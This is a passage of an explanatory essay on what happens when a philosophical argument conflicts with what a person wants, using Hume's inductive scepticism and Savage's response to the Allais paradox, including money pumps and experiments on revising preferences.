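# When a philosophical argument conflicts with what an agent wants

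## The question, and Hume's sceptical argument as a first example

People sometimes will not act on the conclusion of a philosophical argument, even when they can find nothing wrong with the argument. Philosophers have argued that nobody should have been born, that human lives are meaningless, and that persons do not exist. A reader may find no fault in the first of these arguments and still not regret having children. Ranalli points out in *An Ethics of Philosophical Belief* that even the defenders of these positions rarely seem to live by them. Nihilists, for example, apparently do not treat their friends as worthless. But Ranalli also mentions people who have reorganised their lives around philosophical claims about the far future.

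Can a correct philosophical argument conflict with what an agent wants? If so, what would show that the wants are mistaken rather than the argument, and how should the agent act while the conflict lasts? These questions come up in decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of personal identity, and their answers may differ between these fields. The sceptical argument of the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) is a good first example because it is very hard to fault, yet almost nobody, including Hume, has managed to live by it.

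### The argument about past experience

Bread has nourished people so far, and everyone who eats it expects the next loaf to do the same. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume looks for the reasoning behind such expectations. People remember loaves they have already eaten, but their expectation is about one they have not. To get from the memory to the expectation by reason, they would need a further premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones and "that the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". Hume does not explain why reason would need this premise. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* give the likely answer, which is that reason's only evidence here is memory of past experience, and the conclusion goes beyond that evidence.

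So the outcome depends on whether anyone can support this premise, which later writers call the uniformity principle. Hume thinks any argument for it must be one of two kinds.

It might be a demonstration, a mathematical kind of proof whose conclusion nobody can deny without contradiction. But anyone can conceive of nature changing its course tomorrow. That may be far-fetched, but it involves no contradiction, so no demonstration can rule it out.

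Or it might be an argument from experience, that nature has been uniform up to now and so will continue to be. But this argument also infers unobserved cases from observed ones, so it relies on the uniformity principle and cannot support it.

Hume also considers the reply that bread might have some hidden power to nourish, which guarantees the effect. He grants this for the sake of argument and finds that it does not help. People perceive the bread's colour, weight and smell, but not the power. Past meals show at most that those particular loaves had the power at the time. Assuming that the next loaf has it too, because it looks the same, repeats the disputed inference, and every further appeal to experience raises the same question.

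Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* sets out Hume's argument as eight premises and five conclusions, which makes it easier to see which steps a critic might reject. One premise limits demonstration to claims whose denial is a contradiction. Immanuel Kant rejected that limit and held that pure reasoning can establish substantive truths about the world. Other philosophers concede that nobody can prove that the loaf will nourish, but try to prove without appeal to experience that it probably will. The eighth premise is that an inference with no chain of reasoning behind it lacks justification. Some philosophers deny this, and some commentators doubt that Hume ever asserted it. They read him as explaining that expectations come from habit, not as condemning them. Philosophers disagree about which of the proposed faults is real, and many think the problem has no solution.

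### Dinner and backgammon

Hume ends the first book of the *Treatise* with *Conclusion of this book*, where he describes how his reasoning has affected him. He thinks he has shown that reasoning from causes to effects contradicts the belief that objects persist when nobody perceives them, and that the understanding, when it relies only on its own general principles, "leaves not the lowest degree of evidence in any proposition". He writes that he is ready to regard no opinion as more probable than any other. Then he has dinner, plays backgammon and talks with his friends. After three or four hours, the speculations seem to him "cold, and strain'd, and ridiculous".

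Playing backgammon eased Hume's sceptical doubt without answering the argument that led to it. Hume admits that reason could not dispel the doubt and that nature did. The doubt would have faded whether or not the argument was correct, so its fading is poor evidence against the argument.

Hume considers adopting a general rule that no long or refined argument should be accepted, and he sees two problems with it. The rule would end all science and philosophy. The case for it also depends on long and refined reasoning, so anyone who adopts the rule for that reason has already broken it. But accepting every refined argument leads back to total doubt. Hume concludes that the choice is "betwixt a false reason and none at all", and admits that he does not know what ought to be done.

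A few paragraphs later Hume does offer a principle. Reason deserves assent only where it is "lively, and mixes itself with some propensity". For Hume, a lively thought strikes the mind with something like the force of ordinary experience, and a propensity is an inclination the person already has. The belief that fire warms easily meets both conditions, but universal doubt does not, since nobody feels drawn to it for long outside the study. Philosophy can meet them too. Hume goes back to it because he is curious, would like to make a name for himself, and would lose a pleasure by giving it up.

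The principle has an obvious weakness, since superstitions are also lively and mix with very strong propensities. Hume sees this, and prefers philosophy to superstition because philosophical errors are merely ridiculous while religious ones are dangerous. That is a judgement about consequences, which the principle does not supply. The principle also raises a deeper problem for anyone who wants to know whether their inclinations are mistaken. If an argument must suit some inclination before it deserves consideration, an argument against all of a person's inclinations on some matter can never deserve it, however good the argument is.

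### The objection that a sceptic could not act

Hume returned to the subject with a blunter complaint in *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, a section of the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He writes that if sceptical principles prevailed universally and steadily, "all action would immediately cease", and people would sit in a lethargy until they starved. He does not expect this to happen, because "Nature is always too strong for principle".

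The complaint was about two thousand years old by then. Stoic philosophers had made it against Arcesilaus, who led Plato's Academy in the third century BCE and argued that the Stoics' own premises obliged them to suspend judgement about everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arcesilaus* (2005) distinguishes two versions of the complaint. In the first, action without assent is impossible, because assenting to an impression is what moves a person to act. In the second, a person without assent might move about but could not live well, because a good life requires acting on knowledge of what is good and bad.

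To show that action is possible, Arcesilaus pointed to animals, which the Stoics themselves said act directly on their impressions. In the fuller version of this reply that Plutarch gives in *Adversus Coloten*, an impression of something suitable, together with an impulse towards it, is enough for action, and an added opinion only introduces the chance of being wrong. A sceptic who wants to wash goes to the bath and not to the mountain because the bath appears to him to be a bath. A Stoic could answer that this describes how animals move but leaves out the responsible action of a rational being. On living well, Arcesilaus replied that someone who suspends judgement will follow what is "reasonable", meaning what one could reasonably defend after doing it. Scholars still dispute whether he believed this or was only using a Stoic definition against the Stoics.

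Carneades, a later head of the Academy, offered more detailed guidance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism*, he advised people to follow whatever impressions they find convincing, and to examine an impression more thoroughly when more depends on it.

Baxter (2016), in *A Pyrrhonian Interpretation of Hume on Assent*, reads the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, and Hume after him, as relying on a distinction between two kinds of assent. Active endorsement is accepting a view as true for reasons one judges good enough. Passive acquiescence is going along with a view because of how things strike one, as a man might run with a crowd that is shouting about a broken dam without asking whether the dam has broken. The sceptic gives up endorsement but can still do things like eat, because he keeps acquiescence. Baxter concedes that most scholars read Sextus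 differently, as assenting only to reports such as "it appears to me now that eating relieves hunger". He makes the good objection that a report about how things appear will not lead anyone to eat unless it leads to some kind of stand on how things are.

Even if the Stoics were right that a consistent sceptic would starve, Hume's conclusion about bread could still be true. If holding a belief would be disastrous, that is a reason to avoid holding it, but it is not evidence that the belief is false. Hume's conclusion also conflicts with practice less than his despair suggests. If past experience gives no reason to expect bread to nourish us, it also gives no reason to expect bread to poison us or stones to nourish us. A person who accepts the conclusion, and can still act at all, therefore has no grounds for changing her diet.

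### Belief, obligation and preference

An argument may challenge a belief, a view of what one ought to do or think, or a preference. In the example of the loaf of bread, the eater believes that it will nourish her, thinks that she ought to expect this, and wants to eat it. Hume's argument directly challenges the belief and her view that she ought to hold it. It affects her desire for the bread only indirectly, because she wants the bread as a means to something else. Philosophers call this an instrumental preference. If she stopped believing that bread nourishes, she would lose most of her reason for wanting it. She would still want not to be hungry, and if she wants that for its own sake, it is an ultimate preference. Hume held that no preference is contrary to reason, which would mean that no argument could challenge an ultimate preference.

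A person's beliefs can also differ from what she thinks she ought to believe. In *Rational epistemic akrasia for the ambivalent pragmatist*, Sinhababu describes Nevia, a lonely woman with an imaginary friend called Alexius. An argument that looks good to her has persuaded her that a belief is justified to the extent that it helps to satisfy one's desires. Believing in Alexius would end her loneliness, so she concludes that she ought to believe he exists, but she remains certain that he does not. Sinhababu thinks she can rationally remain in this state, while many philosophers think it must involve some irrationality.

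Nevia's case also shows that the word "pragmatic" is ambiguous. It can refer to what an agent wants in practice and would choose if she set the argument aside. It can also refer to what benefits her, meaning whatever would in fact serve her desires. Belief in Alexius is pragmatic in this second sense, even though Nevia cannot bring herself to believe. Hume appeals to both senses when he mentions his dinner, which he wants, and when he charges in the *Enquiry* that "no durable good" can come of extreme scepticism, which is a claim about benefit. People often want things that do not benefit them, so an argument may conflict with an agent's wants and still serve her interests, or the reverse.

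A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. An argument can seem sound to a careful person when it isn't, and she can only go on how it seems. In Ranalli's example, Sarah believes that her partner Clara loves her. She reads a journal article arguing that love does not exist, can't find a fault in it, and loses the belief. A few days later she reads a rebuttal and recovers the belief. The rebuttal is misleading, but neither Sarah nor its author knows this. Both times, Sarah responded competently to how an argument seemed.

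### Four responses

Someone who cannot find a flaw in an argument but does not want to act on its conclusion can act on it anyway, reject a premise, accept the conclusion without acting on it, or hedge.

The case for following an argument's conclusion is that the argument is evidence, and the agent's reluctance may be only habit. Following Hume's conclusion is close to impossible, at least if the Stoics were right about action. In ethics and decision theory, the agent can often follow the conclusion but doesn't want to, which makes those cases harder.

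Kant replied to Hume by rejecting a premise. He said which premise was false and built a theory to explain why. Many people who reject an argument are sure that some premise must be false but can't say which.

Hume at the backgammon table comes nearest to accepting a conclusion without acting on it, although he would say he had no choice. Ranalli defends something related for deep personal convictions. In his view, Sarah may ignore the journal article when she considers whether Clara loves her, even if that makes her epistemically irrational, because a person whose trust in her partner depends on journal findings is failing her partner. He adds that racists may not shelter their convictions in the same way, since the badness of those beliefs outweighs what is lost by giving them up. But racists do not think their convictions are bad. The permission is safe only for people whose convictions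 were right to begin with, and an argument against a conviction puts in doubt whether it was right.

Hedging means giving the argument partial weight. A parent who is 95% confident that her children's lives have value might read a nihilist, become a few percentage points less confident, and carry on much as before. Hume recommends a general version, a "mitigated" scepticism in which total doubt leaves a person somewhat cautious and modest about all their beliefs. Carneades' advice to look harder when more is at stake is also a form of hedging. Hedging works best where actions come in degrees, as gifts of money do, and is of little help to someone deciding whether to have a child.

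### The Moorean reply

In lectures in London in the winter of 1910–11, the English philosopher G. E. Moore used the example of a pencil to answer Hume. Moore said that he knew the pencil existed, and that he could not know this if Hume's principles about knowledge were true. He concluded that at least one of those principles was false. He did so without first finding the flaw in them, because he was surer that the pencil existed than that the principles were true. Someone who gives a Moorean reply rejects an argument because its conclusion is less credible than the denial of one of its premises.

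Logicians call the step from premises to conclusion *modus ponens*, and the step from a false conclusion back to a false premise *modus tollens*. Sinhababu repeats an old saying, "One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens". Both steps are valid, so validity cannot settle which to take.

Suppose that an argument has three premises and that a person is 90% confident of each. She allows a 10% chance that any given premise is false, so the chance that at least one of them is false cannot exceed 30%. If the conclusion follows from the three together, it is true whenever they all are:

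$$P(\text{conclusion}) \;\geq\; P(\text{all three premises}) \;\geq\; 1 - (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.7$$

She is therefore committed to at least 70% confidence in the conclusion, however the premises depend on one another. If they are independent, the minimum rises to about 73%. If she then looks at the conclusion and gives it 5%, her four confidence levels are inconsistent.

She can make her probabilities consistent in many ways. She can raise the conclusion to 70% and leave the premises alone. She can keep the conclusion at 5%, but then her doubts about the premises must add up to at least 95 points rather than 30. If she spreads the doubt evenly, each premise falls to about 68%. If she keeps two premises at 90%, the third must fall to 25% or lower. Or she can compromise by lowering each premise to 80% and raising the conclusion to 40%. Logic requires her to revise at least one probability but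 doesn't determine which.

A Moorean thinks we should keep the everyday belief that a sceptical argument attacks, and some Mooreans think so as a matter of policy. Ranalli describes them as holding that the premises of theoretical arguments can never be better justified than everyday beliefs. This is too strong as a universal rule. Few things seemed more obvious to ordinary people than that the earth stands still, yet the astronomers who said it moves were right. The Moorean reply is only as good as the grounds for confidence in the everyday belief, and saying that one is very sure does not supply those grounds.

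The length of an argument matters as well. If an argument has ten premises, each 90% likely, the guaranteed minimum probability of its conclusion is zero. If the premises are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%. Someone can therefore consistently find every step highly plausible and still reject the conclusion. Hume could not justify a ban on refined reasoning, but this is a good reason to trust it less as it gets longer.

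### Reflective equilibrium, realism and anti-realism

The best-known answer to how she should choose among the repairs grew out of Hume's problem. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman proposed that people justify rules of inference and particular inferences by checking them against each other. They drop a rule if it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and drop an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to give up. John Rawls applied the same procedure to principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called its end point reflective equilibrium, the state someone reaches by adjusting general principles and judgements about cases to each other until they agree. For the person with the four numbers, this means that neither the premises nor her reluctance automatically takes priority. She looks at what else in her thinking supports each of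 them, and gives up whatever she can best do without.

Critics of the method worry that it may only make a person's prejudices consistent. Two people who start from different judgements might both follow it correctly and reach different but coherent sets of principles.

In ethics, how bad that would be depends on whether there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants. Moral realists hold that there are. If they are correct, then when two people contradict each other about morality, at least one of them is mistaken, however coherent both are, and an agent's reluctance to accept a moral conclusion is at most a clue to whether it is true. Moral anti-realists hold that there are no such truths. On their view, a conflict between a moral argument and a preference may be a conflict among the agent's own attitudes, with nothing outside them to settle it. Anti-realists can still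 recognise that she goes wrong if she relies on a false belief about the facts or wants incompatible things.

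## The Allais paradox: a preference given up because of an argument

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given her beliefs and preferences, includes rules about which preferences can go together. Many decision theorists hold that someone who breaks one of these rules has made a mistake, even though they would never tell her what to want. The American statistician Leonard Savage (1917–1971) proposed one of the best-known sets of rules, and in 1952 he found that his own preferences broke one of them. He changed his preference to fit the argument, unlike Hume, who went on expecting bread to nourish him whatever his own argument implied.

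### Two choices over lunch

In May 1952, at a conference on risk in Paris, Savage presented the theory he published two years later in *The Foundations of Statistics*. On this theory, a rational agent acts as if she gives each possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how much she values it. For each option, she multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results to get the option's expected utility. She then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Savage derived this from a few axioms about preferences that he thought a reasonable person would accept on reflection.

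The French economist Maurice Allais was also at the conference, and he thought the theory was wrong. According to Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Allais put two hypothetical choices to Savage during a lunch break. Savage's book gives the amounts in dollars, each worth about ten dollars in 2020.

The first choice is between these two gambles:

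- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000, and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second choice is between these:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $500,000, and an 89% chance of nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and a 90% chance of nothing.

Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Many people do, and Savage's explanation is plausible. When $500,000 is guaranteed, the chance of a much larger fortune does not seem worth even a small risk of getting nothing. In the second choice, the agent will probably get nothing either way, and both gambles have nearly the same chance of winning, so she may as well try for the larger prize.

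But no utilities make both preferences come out right. Write $u(0)$, $u(0.5)$ and $u(2.5)$ for the utilities of nothing, half a million and two and a half million dollars. If gamble 1 has a higher expected utility than gamble 2, then

$$u(0.5) > 0.10\,u(2.5) + 0.89\,u(0.5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(0.5)$ from both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(0.5) > 0.10\,u(2.5) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

If gamble 4 has a higher expected utility than gamble 3, then

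$$0.10\,u(2.5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(0.5) + 0.89\,u(0)$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ from both sides gives

$$0.10\,u(2.5) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(0.5).$$

This is the reverse of the earlier inequality, so the two cannot both be true. Ordinary caution about money cannot reconcile them, because the contradiction holds whatever utilities a person assigns to the amounts, even if her utility for $2,500,000 is only a little higher than her utility for $500,000. Economists call the combination of these two preferences the Allais paradox.

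### How Savage changed his mind

Savage thought that someone who defends a theory of rational choice must carefully examine cases where it seems wrong, then decide whether to keep his first impression or accept what the theory implies. He imagined a lottery with 100 tickets and wrote down what each gamble would pay depending on which ticket won.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
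| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

The probabilities are Allais's. With the last column covered, gamble 3 looks the same as gamble 1, and gamble 4 the same as gamble 2. The last column makes no difference within either choice, because gambles 1 and 2 pay the same on those tickets, and so do gambles 3 and 4.

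The axiom Savage had broken is now usually called the sure-thing principle. It requires that a choice between two options not depend on outcomes that are the same under both. Savage used the name for a looser idea he offered in support of the axiom. He illustrated this idea with a businessman deciding whether to buy property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

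Savage applied this to the table. If a ticket from 12 to 100 wins, it does not matter which gamble in a pair he chose, so only tickets 1 to 11 matter. For those tickets, both choices come down to whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found that he would rather keep the gift. So he preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, as before, and gamble 3 to gamble 4, which reversed his answer at lunch. He wrote of this reversal that "I have corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to gamble 4.

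The sure-thing principle rules out holding both preferences, and Savage chose which one to reverse based on his taste for the safe half million. Someone who would rather have the ten chances in eleven could use the same table to justify keeping her preference for gamble 4 and giving up her preference for gamble 1, and she would be just as consistent. A third person might keep both preferences and reject the principle. The person in the previous section whose four confidence levels did not fit together is in the same situation, as are philosophers whose judgements about populations conflict.

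### Whether Savage had made a mistake

Savage granted that preferences are "entirely subjective" and in an important sense cannot be wrong, but he thought that in a subtler sense they can be. His example is a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to have a radio installed, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he decides his first inclination was a mistake.

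Dietrich and colleagues try to work out what this subtler sense could be. They start from a problem that the philosopher John Broome raised in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013). Broome doubts that people can simply reason their way to the preferences they believe rationality requires, though many writers on rationality describe its requirements and stop there, as if people could. A woman may become convinced that rationality requires her to prefer gamble 3 and still prefer gamble 4, just as someone can be convinced that he ought to like his cousin without liking him any better.

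Savage avoided this difficulty, because he did not reason from the premise that rationality requires the axiom. Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Assuming that one of tickets 1 to 11 wins, rather gamble 3 than gamble 4.
2. Assuming that one of the other tickets wins, just as well gamble 3 as gamble 4.
3. One of tickets 1 to 11 may win.
4. So, rather gamble 3 than gamble 4.

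These steps concern only tickets and money, and none mentions rationality, axioms or Savage's own theory. The first step expresses a preference Savage already had, or at least found in himself as soon as he looked at the table. The argument could move him because it started from something he wanted. Hume's principle, that reason deserves assent where it "mixes itself with some propensity", fits this case better than it fits most philosophical arguments.

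At step 4 Savage had two contradictory preferences, the new one for gamble 3 and the old one for gamble 4. On Broome's account, reasoning can produce a new attitude but can't remove an old one, so the old preference has to go in some other way. Savage describes losing a preference in a different passage, about preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. When he considers such preferences side by side, he finds that at least one "is not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". Presumably something similar happened to his preference for gamble 4.

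Savage might have given up his preference for gamble 3 instead. Dietrich and colleagues look for a mistake he made at lunch that would justify giving up his preference for gamble 4, and they find none. Allais had told him all the prizes and probabilities, and nothing suggests that he misunderstood them. He made no arithmetic errors and did not choose against his better judgement. The difference lay in how he looked at the gambles. Allais's description makes it natural to compare an 89% chance of winning nothing with a 90% chance, and the difference seems trivial. The table makes it natural to compare no chance of winning nothing with a small chance, and this difference feels important. Similarly, $93.85 seems little next to the price of a car but a good deal more on its own.

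Savage thought it was right to judge the gambles using the table and to consider the radio on its own, but he did not say why. Someone could reply that people worry too much about small sums considered in isolation, and that the man in the showroom saw the radio in proportion the first time.

Savage's table also adds a detail that Allais did not give, namely that the tickets on which gamble 3 pays nothing are also tickets on which gamble 4 pays nothing. Allais gave only the probabilities. Two lotteries with separate draws would have fitted his description equally well, and then there would be no set of tickets on which Savage's choice made no difference. Savage could treat the table as just another description of the same gambles because, on his theory, only the prizes and their probabilities matter. An opponent could reply that it also matters how the prizes of one gamble line up with those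 of the other.

When Savage said he had corrected an error, he seems to have meant that he had given up a preference he disowned after looking at the choice in a way he approved of. That is a good reason to call the preference mistaken by Savage's own standards, but not by the standards of someone who looks at the same table and doesn't think the table is a better way to see the choice.

### The money pump

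Savage appealed to his readers' sense of what is reasonable. Other defenders of rules like his try to show that people who break them will lose money. They usually do this with a money pump, a series of trades that is certain to leave the agent worse off even though she finds each trade acceptable.

Suppose an agent has the preferences Savage had at lunch, and she holds gamble 3. A dealer offers her gamble 4 in exchange for gamble 3 and $100. She would pay much more than that to switch, so she accepts. The dealer then draws a ticket and, without showing it to her, tells her whether it is one of tickets 1 to 11.

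If it is not, gamble 4 pays nothing. Gamble 3 would also have paid nothing, so she is $100 poorer than if she had never traded.

If it is, gamble 4 now gives her ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000, and gamble 3 would give her $500,000 for certain. The dealer offers to swap the gambles back for another $100. Like Savage, she would rather have the certain half million, so she pays again. She loses money whichever ticket the dealer draws. In this case she ends up with $500,000 minus $200, when she could have had the full $500,000 by refusing to trade.

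An agent with more appetite for risk would keep gamble 4 at this point, but the dealer can still make her lose money. He gives her gamble 2 to start with, and she pays him $100 to swap it for gamble 1. If she then hears that one of tickets 1 to 11 has come up, she wants her ten chances in eleven back and pays another $100 to reverse the swap. She too does worse on every ticket than if she had kept gamble 2.

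Both series of trades assume that once the agent learns which group the ticket is in, she considers only what can still happen and ignores what she would have won on the other 89 tickets. Savage's preferences at lunch do not imply this. An agent might prefer the certain $500,000 when the other 89 tickets would also have paid $500,000, but prefer the ten chances in eleven when they would have paid nothing. Such an agent keeps gamble 1 in the first choice and gamble 4 in the second, never pays to switch back, and cannot be pumped in either of these ways.

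An agent who breaks the sure-thing principle already cares about tickets that pay the same whichever option she chooses, so it would not be surprising if she still cared about them after the draw had ruled them out, strange as that may seem. The assumption that makes the money pump work is very close to the principle the pump is supposed to support, so someone who rejects the principle can reject the assumption for similar reasons.

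But suppose she accepts the assumption and knows that she will want to change back when she hears "1 to 11". She can avoid the loss in two well-known ways.

One option is resolute choice, a policy that the philosopher Edward McClennen defended. The resolute agent decides at the start to buy gamble 4 and keep it, whatever the dealer says. She pays $100 once and gets the gamble she wanted. But if she hears "1 to 11", she would then prefer to have $500,000 for certain, which she is offered for $100, and her only reason to refuse is her earlier plan. Defenders of resolute choice reply that the plan was the best one available by her own standards, and that an agent who abandons such plans does worse by those standards.

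The other is sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts what she will do later and plans around it. She sees that if she buys gamble 4 she will pay to change back whenever it matters, so she would in effect be paying to end up with gamble 3, which she already has. She refuses the first trade and loses nothing. But she is left with gamble 3, although she prefers gamble 4, and she would pay to have her own later options taken away. If she already held gamble 4, she would pay the dealer $100 to promise not to offer to change it. She could keep that $100 if she trusted herself to refuse his offer later. An agent who maximises expected utility never has to pay to protect her plans from her own later preferences.

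The pump therefore shows only that an agent with Savage's lunchtime preferences must either let her choices depend on what might have happened, stick to plans she no longer likes, or sometimes pay to restrict herself. It does not show that those preferences lead to certain loss. The three options have real drawbacks, and how bad they are is a matter of judgement. Dietrich and colleagues think that Savage was wise not to rely on money pumps, and cite Robin Cubitt and Sugden, who argue that money-pump arguments are invalid in general. Newcomb's problem, discussed in a later section, raises the further question of whether avoiding losses is enough to determine which principles to follow at all.

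### Reasons for keeping both preferences

Allais thought Savage's first answers were reasonable. On his view, an agent can't value a gamble one prize at a time, because certainty has a value of its own, and only gamble 1 offers it. A 1% risk of getting nothing spoils a certainty, but it hardly changes a gamble that will probably pay nothing anyway. If he is right, the prizes on tickets 12 to 100 do matter to the choice, because they determine whether the agent can have certainty.

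Later economists proposed that people make such choices to avoid regret. If an agent takes gamble 2 and gets nothing, she knows she gave up half a million dollars. If she takes gamble 4 and gets nothing, she can tell herself that she would probably have got nothing from gamble 3 either. Avoiding a painful feeling is a normal reason to act, and a person who gives up some expected money to avoid one isn't necessarily confused.

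But regret is a good defence of Savage's first answers only when the draw is hidden or the gambles are separate lotteries. Suppose the agent accepts Savage's table and will see the winning ticket. Ticket 1 is the only one on which she can lose by having taken the risk, and if it is drawn, she sees that she has lost $500,000, whether she took gamble 2 or gamble 4. Her regret would be the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why she should choose differently. If she will not see the ticket, winning nothing gives her more reason for regret after gamble 2 than after gamble 4. After gamble 2, she knows she would have won with gamble 1. After gamble 4, the chance that she would have won with gamble 3 is only 1 in 90, because gamble 4 pays nothing on 90 tickets and gamble 3 pays nothing on 89 of those.

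Fear of regret can also lead people to choose a plainly worse gamble. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example adapted from a 1992 experiment. One gamble pays €30 with a probability of 20%, €9 with a probability of 42%, and otherwise nothing. The second is the same except that the probability of winning €9 is only 38%, so the first is clearly better. But the prizes are arranged so that in one case out of five the first gamble pays nothing while the second pays €30, and someone who especially dreads that result may choose the second. In the 1992 experiment, 42% of 90 subjects chose the second gamble. If fear of regret justifies Savage's first answers, it is hard to see why it would not justify this choice too.

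Disappointment is a better defence because it does not depend on comparing one gamble with another. A person who takes gamble 2 has a 99% chance of at least half a million dollars and will be bitterly disappointed if she gets nothing, whereas a person who takes gamble 4 expects to get nothing. This difference remains even if she accepts the table and sees the winning ticket.

A defender of the sure-thing principle can accept this and deny that the principle has been broken. If disappointment matters to the agent, then getting nothing from gamble 2 is a worse outcome than getting nothing from gamble 4, and the table was wrong to enter both as $0. To see how this works, let nothing have a utility of 0, half a million a utility of 1, and two and a half million a utility of 1.11. Then gamble 3 has an expected utility of 0.11 and gamble 4 one of 0.111, so gamble 4 is slightly better. If disappointment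 takes an amount $d$ from the utility of getting nothing from gamble 2, the expected utility of gamble 2 is

$$0.10 \times 1.11 + 0.89 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (0 - d) = 1.001 - 0.01\,d$$

and this is lower than the 1 that gamble 1 offers as soon as $d$ is greater than 0.1. The agent can then prefer gamble 1 and gamble 4 and still maximise expected utility.

If a theorist may always describe the outcomes more finely until the preferences fit, the principle no longer rules anything out, and a defender of the principle who gives this reply cannot use it to tell anyone that her preferences are mistaken. He needs an independent view about which differences between outcomes it is reasonable to care about, and Savage's argument does not include one. An agent who is asked to give up her preference for gamble 4 can at least ask whether she would really feel the disappointment that is supposed to justify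 that preference, and whether she would mind it that much.

### What other people do when they hear the argument

If the Allais preferences are an oversight, people who have them should want to change them once someone explains the oversight. Psychologists and economists have tested this, with conflicting results.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published an experiment in which 29 participants made Allais's two choices hypothetically. Dietrich and colleagues report that 59% gave the same answers Savage gave at lunch. Slovic and Tversky then showed these people an argument for the sure-thing principle by a fictional "Dr S", and showed the others, who had respected the principle, an argument for Allais's side by "Dr A". Everyone could then choose again. Most people in both groups kept their answers, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S. With so few participants,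 the result could easily have been due to chance.

Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment fifty years later with 147 subjects and real money, and Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, count their results as a confirmation. At first, 60 subjects broke the sure-thing principle and 87 respected it. Of the 60, 32 switched to respecting it after reading an argument for it, but 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it after reading Allais's side. The number of people who broke the principle went from 60 to 61. Before the arguments, the violations had gone in both possible directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 people had Savage's lunchtime preferences, and only 11 had the opposite combination, which nobody had argued for.

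Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, came to a conclusion closer to Savage's. They first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which general rules they would like their choices to follow, without giving them any arguments. They offered six standard axioms, presented with coloured circles in place of gambles, and the opposite of each, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. To encourage serious answers, they told subjects that a rule they selected might be used to make a choice for them, for real money. About 85% of subjects selected each standard axiom, and about 10% selected the opposites.

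The subjects then chose between actual gambles and often broke the rules they had selected. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict and let them change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and changed nothing in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes.

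These figures combine six axioms, and the results were weaker for independence, the axiom that matters most here. Under independence, someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with some third gamble. Allais's choices test this. Gambles 3 and 4 each give an 11% chance of one of two options, either the certain $500,000 or the ten-in-eleven gamble, and an 89% chance of nothing. Gambles 1 and 2 are the same, except that the 89% chance is of $500,000. Of the subjects, 83% selected independence as a rule to follow, and three quarters of those then broke it at least once. When they saw the conflict, they changed their choices in 34% of cases, dropped the axiom in 16%, and left the conflict unresolved in 47%.

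Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested the independence axiom online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts. But people who had selected the opposite of independence, a rule with nothing to recommend it, also changed their choices to fit that rule in 31% of conflicts. So much of the revision may reflect a general willingness to follow a rule one has picked, rather than a discovery that one's choice was wrong. People who did worse on a test of careful thinking were more likely to change their choices than to drop the axiom, while people who did better were about equally likely to do either.

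The reanalysis by Bayle and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They reproduced Nielsen and Rehbeck's results from the published data, then analysed each axiom separately, giving equal weight to each person. People were clearly more willing to correct their choices to fit the standard axiom than to fit its opposite in only two of the six cases. One was transitivity, the rule about A, B and C. The other was the rule that someone who picks an option from a set of three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. Bayle and colleagues tested the second rule again with 451 new subjects. People who had broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for its opposite. This supports Nielsen and Rehbeck's finding about that rule, but it is not evidence about Allais's gambles.

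Bayle and colleagues found no evidence that people see their violations of the independence axiom as mistakes. They suggest that people may either understand the axiom and reject it, or find it too complicated to see that they have broken it. If the second explanation is right, people's decision to stick with their first choice is no more a considered judgement than the choice itself was.

### Why the experiments disagree

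Herweg and colleagues tested whether Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had favoured the axioms. They kept its three stages but changed several things critics had complained about. They left out the absurd opposites, which might have made the standard axioms look good by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants" rather than "decision rules". They displayed the gambles so that subjects could see how the prizes lined up, which makes it easier to notice what one might regret. They also let all subjects revise their decisions, not just those who had selected an axiom and then broken it.

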